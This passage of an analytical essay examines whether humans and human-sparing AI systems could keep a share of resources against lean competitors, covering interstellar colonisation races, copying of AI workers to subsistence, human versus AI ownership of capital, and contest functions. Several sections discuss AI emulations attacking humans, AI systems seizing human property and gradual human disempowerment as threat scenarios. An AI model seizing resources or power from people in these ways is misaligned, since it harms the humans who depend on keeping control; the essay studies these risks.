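A poorer group can also arrive first by gathering resources along the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe to a target 200 light years away at 83% of light speed, and it arrives after 240 years. The other group can manage only 55% of light speed, which would take more than 360 years. It settles nearby stars first, uses their resources to launch a faster probe and arrives after 214 years. The plan works only if the group spends between about 7 and 40 years gathering resources and the richer group makes the mistake of not doing the same. A poorer group could also leave early and in secret, but leaving too early can mean launching a slower probe. Over a billion light years, a gain in speed of one part in a billion makes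 up for a year's wait.

### No hurry except from rivals

Without competitors, there would be almost no reason to rush. Ord calculates that the expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies out of reach each year, but waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20%. If all the rivals agreed to spend a thousand years looking after people before anyone left, they would together lose about one galaxy in five million.

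The same expansion will eventually end competition between distant regions. After about 150 billion years, light will no longer be able to cross from one group of galaxies to the next. No army from outside could then take what the owners of the Local Group held, which includes the Milky Way, Andromeda and about 50 smaller galaxies. This forecast assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that the analysis would need redoing if that is wrong.

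Isolation would not protect a weak owner from rivals inside its own group. Stars will burn for trillions of years after the groups separate, long enough for the slow yearly losses described earlier to add up.

### How many generations?

Hanson's result depends on selection acting over many generations. With hops of 10 light years, a lineage would need more than a billion generations to reach the edge of the reachable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that colonists would not travel this way, because a probe that coasts through empty space needs no more launch energy for a distant galaxy than for a near one. A civilisation could therefore send probes directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would build a base on arrival and send others to the surrounding stars. Two or three generations would then be enough to settle everything, and a tendency to burn resources would have little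 chance to evolve.

Their calculation starts with machines that take Mercury apart and turn half of it into solar collectors. This takes about 31 years because the first collectors power the construction of the next. The collectors would then need the title's six hours to gather the energy for one version of the launch, which sends two fusion-powered probes at 80% of light speed to each of 760 million galaxies. About 116 million galaxies are within reach at 50% of light speed, and about 4.1 billion at 99%. If each self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, gathering the energy would take 11,400 years, which is still short on this scale.

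Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are those about dust and rocket efficiency. If space held ten times as many large dust grains as they assume, travel beyond the Local Group would become difficult. Colonists would then have to make shorter hops, and Hanson's model would apply better.

Direct flights might also be easy to beat, because a probe that lands at one star has not yet claimed the other hundred billion in that galaxy. If a rival fleet aimed at many stars arrived 20,000 years later, the first probe's descendants could have spread at most 20,000 light years, leaving most of a galaxy as large as ours unclaimed. The rival could therefore still compete for most of the galaxy despite arriving second.

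### Frontier selection in living things

Biologists have watched selection act on real frontiers. Cane toads have been spreading across northern Australia since their introduction to Queensland in 1935, and their front now moves several times faster than it did in the early decades. Toads at the front tend to have longer legs than those behind. The fastest toads reach new ground first and breed with each other there, so their offspring are faster still.

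Causes are hard to establish in the wild because the land and climate change as the animals advance. Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017, *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*) avoided this problem by letting red flour beetles spread along 60 rows of small boxes joined by two-millimetre holes. In some rows, the beetles bred where they ended up. In the others, the experimenters shuffled the beetles between boxes each generation, keeping the number in each box the same, so that the best travellers could not gather at the front.

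After eight generations, the populations that could evolve at the front were spreading 6% faster than the shuffled ones. When there was little crowding, descendants of beetles from the front dispersed 92% more than descendants of those from the core. But their growth rate was 9.9% lower than that of the shuffled beetles. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues suspect that harmful genes had become common at the front by chance, because only a few beetles founded each new population. The distance covered also varied almost twice as much among the evolving rows as among the shuffled ones, so luck strongly influenced which population got furthest.

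A similar experiment with another species of beetle had the same overall result. *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* (Ochocki 2017) compared nine natural invasions with nine shuffled ones, and the natural ones had spread farther and faster after ten generations.

Frontiers do not always select for using up resources, however. Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, found that single-celled organisms at the edge of an expanding population evolved to disperse more but feed more prudently. They attribute this to a trade-off between travelling well and feeding greedily. AI colonists might not face the same trade-off, but the experiment shows that the fastest colonists need not be the most wasteful.

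These experiments also make the argument from few generations less reassuring. *Genetic architecture of dispersal behaviour in the post-harvest pest and model organism* reports that deliberate selection produced an extreme difference between high- and low-dispersal flour beetles in just two generations, though most of the difference came from the low-dispersal lines. Selection can act this quickly if the variation is already there, and in the 60-row experiment, too, the difference in dispersal probably came from genes the founders already carried.

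Exact copying would prevent new pure expanders from appearing by mutation, as well as the build-up of harmful errors that seems to have slowed the beetles' breeding. But if one in a thousand of the first systems to leave is a pure expander, exact copying preserves it as well as it preserves the others. The pure expanders' share then depends on how much faster they are, if at all, so the payload argument matters more than the number of generations. If human-sparing probes lose only a trillionth of their speed, selection has almost nothing to act on, even over a very long race.

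### Unclaimed space, settled systems and Earth

The speed of light does not guarantee weak competitors any unclaimed space. Human-sparing systems could get a large share of that space if they launched at about the same time as their rivals, had enough resources to reach the same top speed, and carried their values as data instead of using resources to support people along the way. Then their share of the frontier would probably be close to their share of the early launches. If they launched late or were clearly slower, they might get only a small region around their starting point.

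Settled systems are better protected because the fastest colonists are moving away from them and, as the previous section explained, their first owners may be able to hold them for a very long time. But these systems might still have little slack, because their populations could grow until they used up all the available resources.

The race would start at Earth, and the rivals would first compete for the material and sunlight around it. Solar collectors built from Mercury could cut off Earth's light within a few decades, while the Local Group would not become isolated until more than 100 billion years after the Sun had died. For people alive today, the speed of light therefore matters mainly because it gives AI systems a reason to hurry.

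Yet sparing Earth might barely slow a racer. Once a system had surrounded the Sun, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would lengthen a six-hour launch by about ten microseconds. Looking after people before then would delay it more. If that pushed the launch back by a year, the system could catch up over a billion light years by flying one part in a billion faster, unless its probes were already flying as fast as possible.

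## Would slow replication keep AI populations above subsistence?

A star system that nobody can attack can still fill up with its owners' copies. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another, and each new copy leaves less for the rest. How long the surplus lasts depends on how fast copies multiply compared with the resources they need to work.

### A model of copied workers

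Suppose that N running copies work with an amount R of resources that nobody can manufacture, such as land, minerals and sunlight. If technology is at level A, their total output is

Y = A R^a N^(1 − a)

The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much output depends on resources. If a is 0.25, then 1% more resources adds about 0.25% to output, and 1% more copies adds about 0.75%. If the copies share the output equally, each receives

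Y/N = A (R/N)^a

Income per copy falls as the number of copies rises. Once it equals the cost of running a copy, further copying is no longer profitable, and the population is in a Malthusian condition.

Income per copy grows at the growth rate of A, plus a times the gap between the growth rates of R and N. It therefore holds steady or rises as long as

growth of N ≤ growth of R + (growth of A)/a

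Suppose that a is 0.25, that technology improves by 3% a year, and that new mines and solar farms add 2% a year to the resources in use. The number of copies can then grow by 14% a year without reducing income per copy. If it doubles every year (a continuous growth rate of 69%), income per copy falls by about 13% a year. Copies that began with an income of ten times their running cost would then have no slack left after about 17 years. If their number grew by 20% a year, their slack would last about 150 years.

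Better technology doesn't keep copies above subsistence in the long run. When a is 0.25, doubling A lets the same resources support 16 times as many copies, but each is no richer than before. Cheaper hardware doesn't keep them above subsistence either, because a lower running cost also lowers the income at which copying stops.

The result depends heavily on a, and nobody knows what a's value would be in an AI economy. In a competitive market, a equals the share of income that goes to owners of natural resources. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts that share at about 5% today. The table varies a and keeps the other numbers from the example.

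| a | Fastest growth of copies that doesn't lower their income | Time until copies that earn ten times their running cost have no slack, if they double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62% a year | 630 years |
| 0.25 | 14% a year | 17 years |
| 0.5 | 8% a year | 7.5 years |

The reassuring result in the top row can't be right, since 630 doublings would produce more copies than there are atoms in the observable universe. Land and energy would become scarce long before that, and their owners would collect a larger share of income. Trammell and Patel think this share may stay low for a long time but will presumably approach 100% as technology matures and solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

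Technology can't improve forever either. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, calculates that productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is hard to believe. Once A stops growing, copies get poorer if they multiply faster than resources, and the speed of light limits resource growth to 0.3% a year after a thousand years of expansion, so any steady rate of copying will eventually use up the slack. If a is 0.25 and neither resources nor technology grow, a tenfold margin lasts 13 years when copies double every year and about 920 years when they grow by 1% a year.

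### Chips, robots and power stations

A program can copy itself in minutes, but the copy can't work until it has a chip, electricity and, for physical jobs, a body. The number of running copies can therefore grow only as fast as the supply of hardware, unless engineers reduce the computing power each copy needs.

Hardware is growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate. The total computing power in use tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the computing power each copy needs also halved every year, a year in which hardware tripled would allow six times as many copies. But chip makers still draw money, workers and electricity from a much larger economy, and they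 could hardly keep up this pace if they had to supply these themselves.

Robots are at an earlier stage. Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Counts for the first half of 2026 range from about 19,100 (TechNode, *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments*, 2026) to more than 22,000 (Counterpoint Research, *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026*), both nearly four times the figure for a year earlier. Over 60% of the robots in Counterpoint Research's count went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and only 13% went to manufacturing. TechNode reports a forecast of 500,000 shipments a year by 2030, or roughly one new robot a year for every 7,000 people now working.

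If robots could build more robots, a shortage of human workers would no longer limit growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how quickly such an economy could reproduce itself, using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment and buildings each one holds. The estimate assumes that machines do all the work and every product goes into further growth. With the production methods of 2017, output would double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but to well under two years. Without fossil fuels, it would be closer to two years than to one. The result would hardly change even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they make up only a small part of total output.

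Other estimates vary widely. In Hanson's 2001 growth model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machine workers cut the doubling time of the world economy from 16 years to 18 months. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* suggests about a month, on the grounds that factories can already double their capital within weeks or months. Binder's estimate probably deserves more weight, because it includes the mines, buildings and power stations that factories depend on. Growth would be slower in the early years, when Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

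What AI copies earn also depends on which things are slow to build. Scarce chips keep the number of copies low, so each earns a lot, whereas a shortage of ports, railways and power lines leaves each copy with less to work with, so it earns less. Barnett thinks this second kind of shortage could lower wages soon after AI can replace human workers, because the world's computing power doubles every few years while doubling America's railways would be a huge undertaking. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would greatly speed up growth, but that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

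Minerals probably wouldn't limit growth at first, since mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's tables. Energy would become a limit within decades. People now use energy equal to about 1/9,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so an economy whose energy use doubled every year would need all of that sunlight after 13 years.

### Plague, wages and birth rates

Slow reproduction did not make humans rich for most of history. Barnett notes that for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, technology improved too slowly to make up for the shortage of good land, so growing populations kept returning to subsistence. A population that grows by 1% a year takes 70 years to double, which is very slow compared with chips but was fast compared with medieval improvements in farming.

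The Black Death shows how long slack can last when a population recovers slowly. Plague killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351, which left the survivors with more land each. If a was 0.5 on medieval farms, halving the number of workers would have raised output per worker by 41%. English labourers gained even more. Their wages bought roughly twice as much a century later, partly because new outbreaks had kept the population shrinking. Parliament tried in 1351 to hold wages at their old level by law, without lasting success. Most of the gain disappeared when the population grew again in the sixteenth century.

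AI workers would have far less time to enjoy such a gain. If a disaster erased half of the running copies but spared the chips, the owners could replace the copies within hours. If it destroyed the chips too, replacing the chips might take about one doubling time.

From the nineteenth century onwards, incomes rose in industrial countries because technology improved faster than the population grew. Birth rates then fell as more children survived, parents gained access to contraception, and schooling made each child more expensive. Women in most countries once had five or six children each, and the world average is now a little over two. This decline made the income gains easier to keep. Trammell and Patel point out that parents whose children will live on wages must choose between having more children and investing more in each one.

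An AI copy arrives fully trained, so its maker faces no such choice. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) considers an upload, a software copy of a human mind, who works as a lawyer and is deciding whether to copy herself. She may agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on a lawyer's wages. If wages are high enough, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings, so the original lawyer pays nothing. Bostrom's proposal to require parents to endow their offspring would therefore work only if it also kept new copies from starting life in debt.

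### Would restraint last?

Hanson argues that it would hardly matter if most uploads refused to make copies that would have to work for low pay, because a few willing uploads would go on copying until wages fell to the lowest level that any of them would accept. Many of the world's lawyers might then be copies of one person. Investors would speed up the copying by lending to the uploads most willing to work hard for little pay.

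Even if almost all AI systems limit their replication, a few that don't can undo the effect. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 AI systems limit their growth to 14% a year, the rate at which income stays steady in the first example, while the remaining one doubles every year. Its copies outnumber all the others after about 12 and a half years. The restrained systems get poorer too, because they compete with those copies for the same work and resources.

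Hanson's human example is less conclusive. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century. At that rate, if everyone stayed in the community and married within it, 1,000 Hutterites would have about eight million descendants in the sixth generation. But Hutterite families have become much smaller since the middle of the twentieth century. People don't inherit their parents' wishes exactly, and wishes can change before selection has much effect. Exact copying and yearly doubling would make such a reversal less likely among AI systems.

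Selection need not favour the fastest copying. Hanson expects uploads that copy recklessly to become numerous for a while and then lose out, because they would earn too little on what they spent. The uploads that got the best long-term return from copies, training and rest would eventually win. They would cut any spending that didn't pay, including spending on people.

Companies, rather than the AI systems themselves, may decide how many copies to run. A company with many competitors would run another copy whenever it earned more than it cost. A monopolist would stop sooner, because each new copy lowers the earnings of the others. If each copy earns what it adds to total output, a monopolist's profit is highest when

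earnings per copy = running cost/(1 − a)

If a is 0.25, copies then earn a third more than they cost. With five equal competitors, the margin falls to about 5%. Concentrated ownership could therefore preserve some slack. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five companies owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. But that slack would belong to the companies, and each could gain by running more copies than its rivals expected.

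### Poor workers and rich owners

In the model so far, the copies share all the output. If someone else owns the resources, the owner collects a fraction a of the output as rent. Suppose a is 0.25 and the number of copies grows 10,000-fold, while land and technology stay the same. Total output rises 1,000-fold and income per copy falls to a tenth. The rent on every piece of land rises 1,000-fold, so someone whose field earned £1,000 a year now gets £1 million. Landowners can therefore have a large surplus while AI workers live at subsistence.

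People without property would be in serious trouble. A good maize field turns roughly 0.3% of sunlight into food energy. A solar farm on the same land could turn about 10% into electricity, even if half the ground lay empty between the panels. The land that feeds one person, who uses about 100 watts, could therefore power more than 30 machines that each use as much, and the machines' owners could probably outbid a farmer for it. Barnett gives a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100, but stresses that people could still live well on dividends, public support or charity.

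Hanson has long thought that humans could prosper as owners. In the 1994 essay, he advised readers to spread their savings across assets such as shares and property before wages fell. In the 2001 model, once machines can do human jobs, wages fall as fast as the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, a wage of $30 an hour falls below $1 within ten years. Yet income per human can rise quickly if people keep a fixed fraction of capital. Some might also keep good wages if customers wanted human service as a status symbol. If jobs that only humans could do brought in 5% of total income, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages would rise with total output.

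Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a similar society of emulated minds in more detail. *What the Future Holds* quotes a short version of his view that the tiny fraction of future humans who aren't robots might stay rich while most of our descendants live near subsistence.

The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) accepted that humans would be very rich in this scenario but doubted that they would be safe. If emulations thought like humans, they would probably attack the first generation of people they met. They would live through years in a single day, so a small risk in each of their generations would build up quickly. At a thousand times human speed, a 30-year generation lasts 11 days, so a 1% chance of an attack in each generation would mean a 28% chance every year.

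In a 1994 essay, Hanson anticipated the worry that uploads might revolt. He observed that short people could kill all the tall ones but don't, partly because they have tall friends and partly because another group might be the next target. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommended letting uploads live, work and trade with everyone else, and warned against treating them as property. These measures are a reason to expect fewer revolts, but not a guarantee, especially if AI systems lack the human feelings that such friendships depend on.

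### Would humans remain the owners?

Trammell and Patel's essay, published in December 2025, mostly takes human ownership for granted and asks which humans would own the wealth. Today, extra machines lose value when there aren't enough workers to run them, which limits what their owners gain by building more. Full automation would remove that limit. Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with the people who were richest at the start, saved the most and invested for long-term growth, or with their heirs. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, because workers equipped with modern machines would no longer give them a special advantage.

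Many people would begin with almost no assets that could protect them. The poorer half of Americans own about 1% of the shares held by American households. Much of their wealth is in housing, and Trammell and Patel see little use for an ordinary house in Kansas City in a robot economy. *Superintelligence 17* quotes one remedy, in which the government buys every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18 and temporarily forbids them to sell it.

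Critics argue that the same logic favours AI systems over humans. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi argues that if AI systems can own property, those that aim for the highest returns will eventually own nearly everything, even if nobody takes anything from humans. People who spent part of their income would fall behind, much as human-sparing systems fall behind lean ones. If the law barred AI systems from owning property, they would struggle to do business, and thezvi doubts that the property system could then work well.

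Jan Kulveit, citing an essay by Beren Millidge, gives a different reason to expect the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know more than people about which were worth buying. Someone who spread their savings across every listed company in 1994 would eventually have owned some of the most successful internet companies. People might not be able to do the same if the most valuable new assets never reached a public market. Trammell and Patel also expect private firms to capture more of the best returns, although they focus on inequality among humans.

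Other critics doubt that powerful AI systems would respect human property. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Dos Capital*, compares relying on property rights to waving a handwritten ownership claim at the sea. thezvi adds that wealthy groups without power have often lost their property to stronger ones, and that AI systems might take human property while respecting each other's.

Trammell and Patel think people could keep some political power without being economically useful, because even a few people can do great damage, for example with biological weapons. Kulveit answers that such weapons threaten humans much more than machines. If the weapons did give people leverage, a state would also have a reason to keep fewer people or control them more tightly.

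Automated states might also neglect their citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues warned in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Binder compares such states to oil states, whose rulers can ignore their people. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that AI that replaces workers would make existing powers more effective and harder to remove.

These objections show that Hanson's assumption of a fixed human fraction of capital is the hardest part to secure, though they don't prove that human ownership would end. A very small tax could support everyone in such a rich economy, as thezvi accepts, but someone would have to be able to collect it. Land is easier to tax than machines because nobody can move it abroad. Trammell and Patel note that taxes on natural resources can raise no more than those resources earn, which is a small part of income today. If AI populations grew until land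 and energy were scarce, such taxes could raise far more.

### What a delay could achieve

Slow replication helps only if no competitor can avoid it. Suppose one country doubles its automated economy every year, while another limits itself to doubling every two years. If they start at the same size, the faster economy is 32 times as large after ten years. The slower country might keep more slack per copy for a while, but it could become too weak to defend it. Delays in building chip factories or power stations slow everyone without any agreement, but competitors would have strong reasons to shorten them.

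While the slack lasts, its owners could use some of it to provide for people. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and thinks that output would be possible within about a decade of full automation. If AI copies then kept multiplying for centuries, people would need a lasting claim on resources to keep that standard.

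Slow replication therefore protects a human share only if people secure such a claim before the slack runs out. Trammell and Patel suggest that limits on spending might be needed to stop people from using up assets that they and their heirs would have to live on forever. Once growth ends, a family that sells 1% of its remaining land every year has about 37% of it after a century and less than 0.01% after a thousand years. A ban on such sales could prevent this, but someone would have to enforce it long after human labour had lost its value.

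## Do diminishing returns to resources protect those who hold little?

A family that never sells its land can still end up with neighbours who own a million times as much. Whether the family keeps its land then depends partly on how much the neighbours' extra resources strengthen them as competitors.

Economists use "diminishing returns" for two effects that have opposite consequences for the poor. In the model of copied workers, each extra worker on the same land adds less output, so copying pushes incomes down to subsistence. In competition between owners, diminishing returns help those who own less. If a system's second million chips add less to its power than its first million did, its lead in power over a rival with few chips is proportionally smaller than its lead in chips. Both effects can occur at once, so AI workers might live at subsistence while small landowners stayed safe.

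### A contest between 1 and 99

A contest function gives each side's chance of winning from the resources that every side commits. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, examined one that the economist Gordon Tullock had used to study lobbying. If side i commits an amount x_i, then

share of side i = x_i^m / (x_1^m + x_2^m + … + x_n^m)

The share can be a side's probability of winning the whole prize or the fraction of the prize it receives. The exponent m measures how much size affects the share. In *Technologies of Conflict*, Jia and Skaperdas (2011) interpret m as the absence of noise, so the contest is a lottery in which strength doesn't matter when m is close to zero, and the stronger side always wins when m is very large.

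The table shows how a side with 1 unit fares against a rival with 99. In the last column, the two sides use the formula to split everything they own five times in a row, committing all they have each time.

| m | Small side's share after one contest | After five contests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 46% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | Practically nothing |

Each contest raises the ratio between the two sides' holdings to the power m. The holdings converge when m is below 1 and diverge when it is above 1, even if they start close. With m at 2, a side that begins with 45% of the total has 0.16% after five contests.

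These results assume that the sides divide the prize. If a single contest decides who takes everything, the small side has a 91% chance of ruin even when m is 0.5. If m is 1 and the sides fight over one unit at a time, the small side's average holding stays at 1%, but it eventually loses everything by chance in 99 cases out of 100.

Diminishing returns could also slow the growth of large holders. Suppose that resources grow in proportion to X^m instead of X, and that a human-sparing system spends a fraction f of its growth on people. Its size relative to a lean rival then approaches a limit:

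relative size = (1 − f)^(1/(1 − m))

A system that spends 10% of its growth on people levels off at 81% of its rival's size when m is 0.5, and at 35% when m is 0.9. When growth was proportional to size, this ratio kept falling toward zero.

### Large holders can divide themselves

A large holder can avoid diminishing returns by splitting up its resources. With m at 0.5, the holder of 99 units could enter the contest as 99 separate teams of one unit each and pool their winnings afterwards. The small side would then be one of a hundred equal competitors, and its share would fall from 9% back to 1%. Similarly, a system that grew too slowly because of its size could run itself as many small systems. This should be easy for AI systems that can copy themselves, so a large holder should rarely do much worse than it would at m = 1.

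Rules can prevent a large party from splitting up to gain a larger total share. Germany has about 150 times as many people as Malta but only 16 times as many seats in the European Parliament, which corresponds to an m of about 0.55. Germany might gain seats if its sixteen states joined the European Union separately, but the other members would have to agree. Rivals without common rules have no such protection against a competitor that splits up.

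Division also helps less when the teams repeat each other's work. If 99 teams search the same program for security flaws, they will find many of the same flaws. A small competitor then does better than its size implies, at least until the large one gives its teams different programs to search.

### When the weaker side fights harder

So far each side has committed everything it owns, but a rich side may have better uses for its resources than fighting. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) describes Hirshleifer's finding that the poorer side has more reason to fight, so conflict can make incomes more equal.

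Suppose two sides can use each unit of resources either to produce one unit of income or to fight. All income goes into a common pool, and with m at 1, each side's share of the pool equals its share of the total fighting. A side with 1 unit does best to put all of it into fighting. Its rival, with 99 units, does best to fight with 9 and produce with 90. The rival then gets 81 units of income and the small side gets 9. If the rival fought harder, it would lose more from shrinking the pool than it would gain from taking a larger share.

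This result is encouraging for the weak, but it requires that the small side can reach all of its rival's income. It also assumes that the rival considers only the present year. A more patient rival might accept a bad year to get rid of the small side for good.

People can't put all their resources into fighting, because they need some to survive. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, concludes that a world without a ruler lasts only if returns to fighting diminish strongly and each party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. A system that supports people has a higher minimum than one that doesn't, so its income would fall below that minimum sooner.

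Losers may keep something if the winner can't find or reach all of it. For contests with refuges, poor information or tired victors, Hirshleifer proposed a function that depends on the difference between the two commitments instead of their ratio:

share of side 1 = 1/(1 + e^(k(x_2 − x_1)))

The parameter k measures how decisive the difference between the two sides' commitments is. With k at 0.04, a side that commits nothing against a rival's 99 units still keeps a 1.9% share. But if the rival's commitment grows tenfold, to 990 units, that share falls to less than one part in 10^17. Such protection would be little use against rivals that kept growing.

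*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) uses the same kind of function to model rivals who build up power over generations and repeatedly compete for a fixed prize. Closely matched rivals push each other to keep up, while those who fall far behind give up. With the costs from one of the paper's simulations, equality among fully armed rivals is stable with 12 rivals but not with 13, because with 13 each one's extra power makes too little difference to justify its upkeep. If one of the 13 comes to dominate, it wins 82% of the time, and each of the others wins 1.5% of the time without making any effort.

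That model assumes that power has a maximum level and that competitors look only one generation ahead. Papazyan finds that if competitors are instead patient enough, equality becomes the only stable outcome, because reaching the maximum takes a temporary sacrifice and the benefits last forever. AI systems might well be that patient, but their power may not have a maximum that a small holder could reach.

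### Does strength in battle grow faster than numbers?

The best-known argument for increasing returns comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who wrote about air combat during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a simple derivation. Suppose that R red units and G green units shoot at each other, and that each red unit destroys r enemy units per hour and each green unit g. Then

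R′ = −gG and G′ = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant during the battle. A force's strength is therefore proportional to the quality of its units and to the square of their number. If the reds are twice as numerous and each green is three times as effective, the reds win with half their force left, because 2² is greater than 3. If the greens can fight the two halves of the red force one after the other, the greens win with 58% of their own force left.

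The square law applies when many units can attack one target. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* contrasts this with separate duels, in which the larger group's extra members have to wait their turn. Strength then grows only in proportion to numbers, which is the linear law. Artillery that fires blindly into an area also follows the linear law, since a smaller force is harder to hit.

Hirshleifer points out that the stronger side always wins in Lanchester's equations, so m is in effect infinite, not 2, even under the square law. The two laws differ in how much the winner loses. If 99 units attack 1 equally good unit, they lose about one unit in a series of duels, but only about 0.005 units if they can all shoot at it at once. A weak holder relies on the losses it can inflict on an attacker, and under the square law it would inflict almost none.

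Real battles give the square law little support. It became the standard choice after a researcher fitted it in 1954 to data from the battle of Iwo Jima, according to Stymfal (2022). *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that it accounts for 99% of the variation in those data. But the linear law accounts for 90%, and a third law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, accounts for 94%.

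The tank battle of Kursk fits much worse. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, cite a study in which the linear law accounted for 62% of the variation and the square law for 29%. They also found that from the fourth day on, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that no basic law fitted either battle well. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on land battles, none of which established the square law.

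*On the Production of Victory* (2002), a study of battles from 1600 to 1973, found that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout. In the estimates that Jia and Skaperdas reproduce from it, an attacker with three times the defender's numbers was about 5 percentage points more likely to win than one with twice the numbers. The contest function gives the same difference when m is 0.5, and 8 points when m is 1. Better leadership raised the chance of winning by 45 points, though the historians who rated the leaders already knew who had won.

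This is a rough sign of diminishing returns within a single battle. It probably understates the value of numbers, because commanders send larger forces where they expect more resistance. A country with more soldiers can also fight more battles, so a weaker army may win a surprising number of them and still lose the war. Similarly, a large holder of resources can enter many teams in a contest.

### Economies of scale among AI systems

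Companies gain from size in many ways, yet most stop growing long before they own a whole economy. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, attributes this to coordination costs, which rise faster than the number of employees. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and any pair may have a misunderstanding or a feud. Managers also have to check that employees are working for the company rather than themselves.

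If every worker were an AI loyal to the same chief executive, most of the costs of conflicting aims would disappear. Mergers would also bring more of their usual benefits, such as letting a carmaker that owns its steel supplier get steel without paying a supplier's profit margin. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* suggests that some countries might put all their productive resources under one AI system and outcompete those that refused.

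Research gives large holders another advantage. Suppose each unit of resources earns one unit a year, and a project costing half a unit makes its owner 1% more productive. A holder of 99 units recovers the expense in about six months, while a holder of 1 unit needs 50 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) includes increasing returns from technological progress among the arguments for very rapid growth, since one discovery can improve production everywhere. Small holders would benefit if they could copy the discovery or buy it cheaply, but would fall behind if its owner kept it secret. Copies of one AI could share discoveries with each other, which *AGIs as collectives* predicts would make them more efficient as a group.

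Loyalty doesn't remove every limit on size. A central planner still has to wait for news from distant places. An AI that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would experience the eight-minute delay between the Sun and Earth as nearly six days. A message from the nearest other star would seem to take 4,200 years. Large systems would have to let their distant parts make their own decisions, so they would lose some of the advantages of acting as one.

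That would weaken increasing returns but might not produce diminishing ones. A system whose parts work independently can still send a hundred times as many parts into a contest as a rival one-hundredth its size. Small holders could also merge or share research costs if they trusted each other enough, though distance makes this harder for them too.

### Why slow gains in capability can still decide a contest

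AI developers have generally found that each further improvement in a language model's accuracy requires multiplying the computing power, not just adding a fixed amount. If every doubling brings the same small gain, a system with a hundred times its rival's computing power is only six or seven of those gains ahead. This seems to strongly protect those with few resources.

Chess ratings show why it may not be. In the usual system, a player who leads by d rating points has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 against the other player, ignoring draws. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds s points. A system with x times as much computing power then has odds of x^m to 1, where

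m = s/120

If doubling computing power adds 60 points, m is 0.5 and the small side does better than its size implies, but if it adds 240 points, m is 2 and the small side has almost no chance. Skill rises with the logarithm of computing power in both cases, so logarithmic scaling is compatible with any value of m. The outcome depends on how much each doubling improves a side's chances against an opponent.

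Ordinary tests don't measure how AI systems would fare against each other. They score each system on a fixed set of questions, so two systems that score 90% and 91% look almost equal. But if the extra 1% includes the ability to break into the other's power stations, the better system may win everything.

Repetition can also turn a small advantage into a large one. Suppose two rivals with 100 units each play for one unit at a time, and the better one has a 51% chance of winning each round. If they play until one has nothing left, the better one ends up with all 200 units about 98% of the time.

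A large holder can also use its computing power to run more copies of an existing system instead of training a cleverer one. Twice as many copies can do roughly twice as much work if there are enough separate tasks. More chips would therefore still be an advantage even if additional training added almost nothing.

### Would people hold the resources?

An m of about 1 seems a reasonable starting assumption for competition among large AI systems without common rules, because large holders can usually avoid diminishing returns by dividing their efforts. Research and central control may push m higher. If m is about 1, a human-sparing system with 1% of all resources could expect to keep about 1% on average, minus what it lost by spending on people. It would have no special protection against bad luck, and if m were above 1, its share would tend to shrink.

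People who competed without AI systems would do much worse. Suppose they hold 1% of all resources but use each unit only a hundredth as effectively as AI systems do. With m at 1, their share is 0.01%. With m at 0.5, it is about 1%, compared with 9% if they were as effective as their rivals, so being less effective cancels the whole benefit of diminishing returns. To compete on equal terms, they would need AI systems as good as their rivals' to manage what they own.

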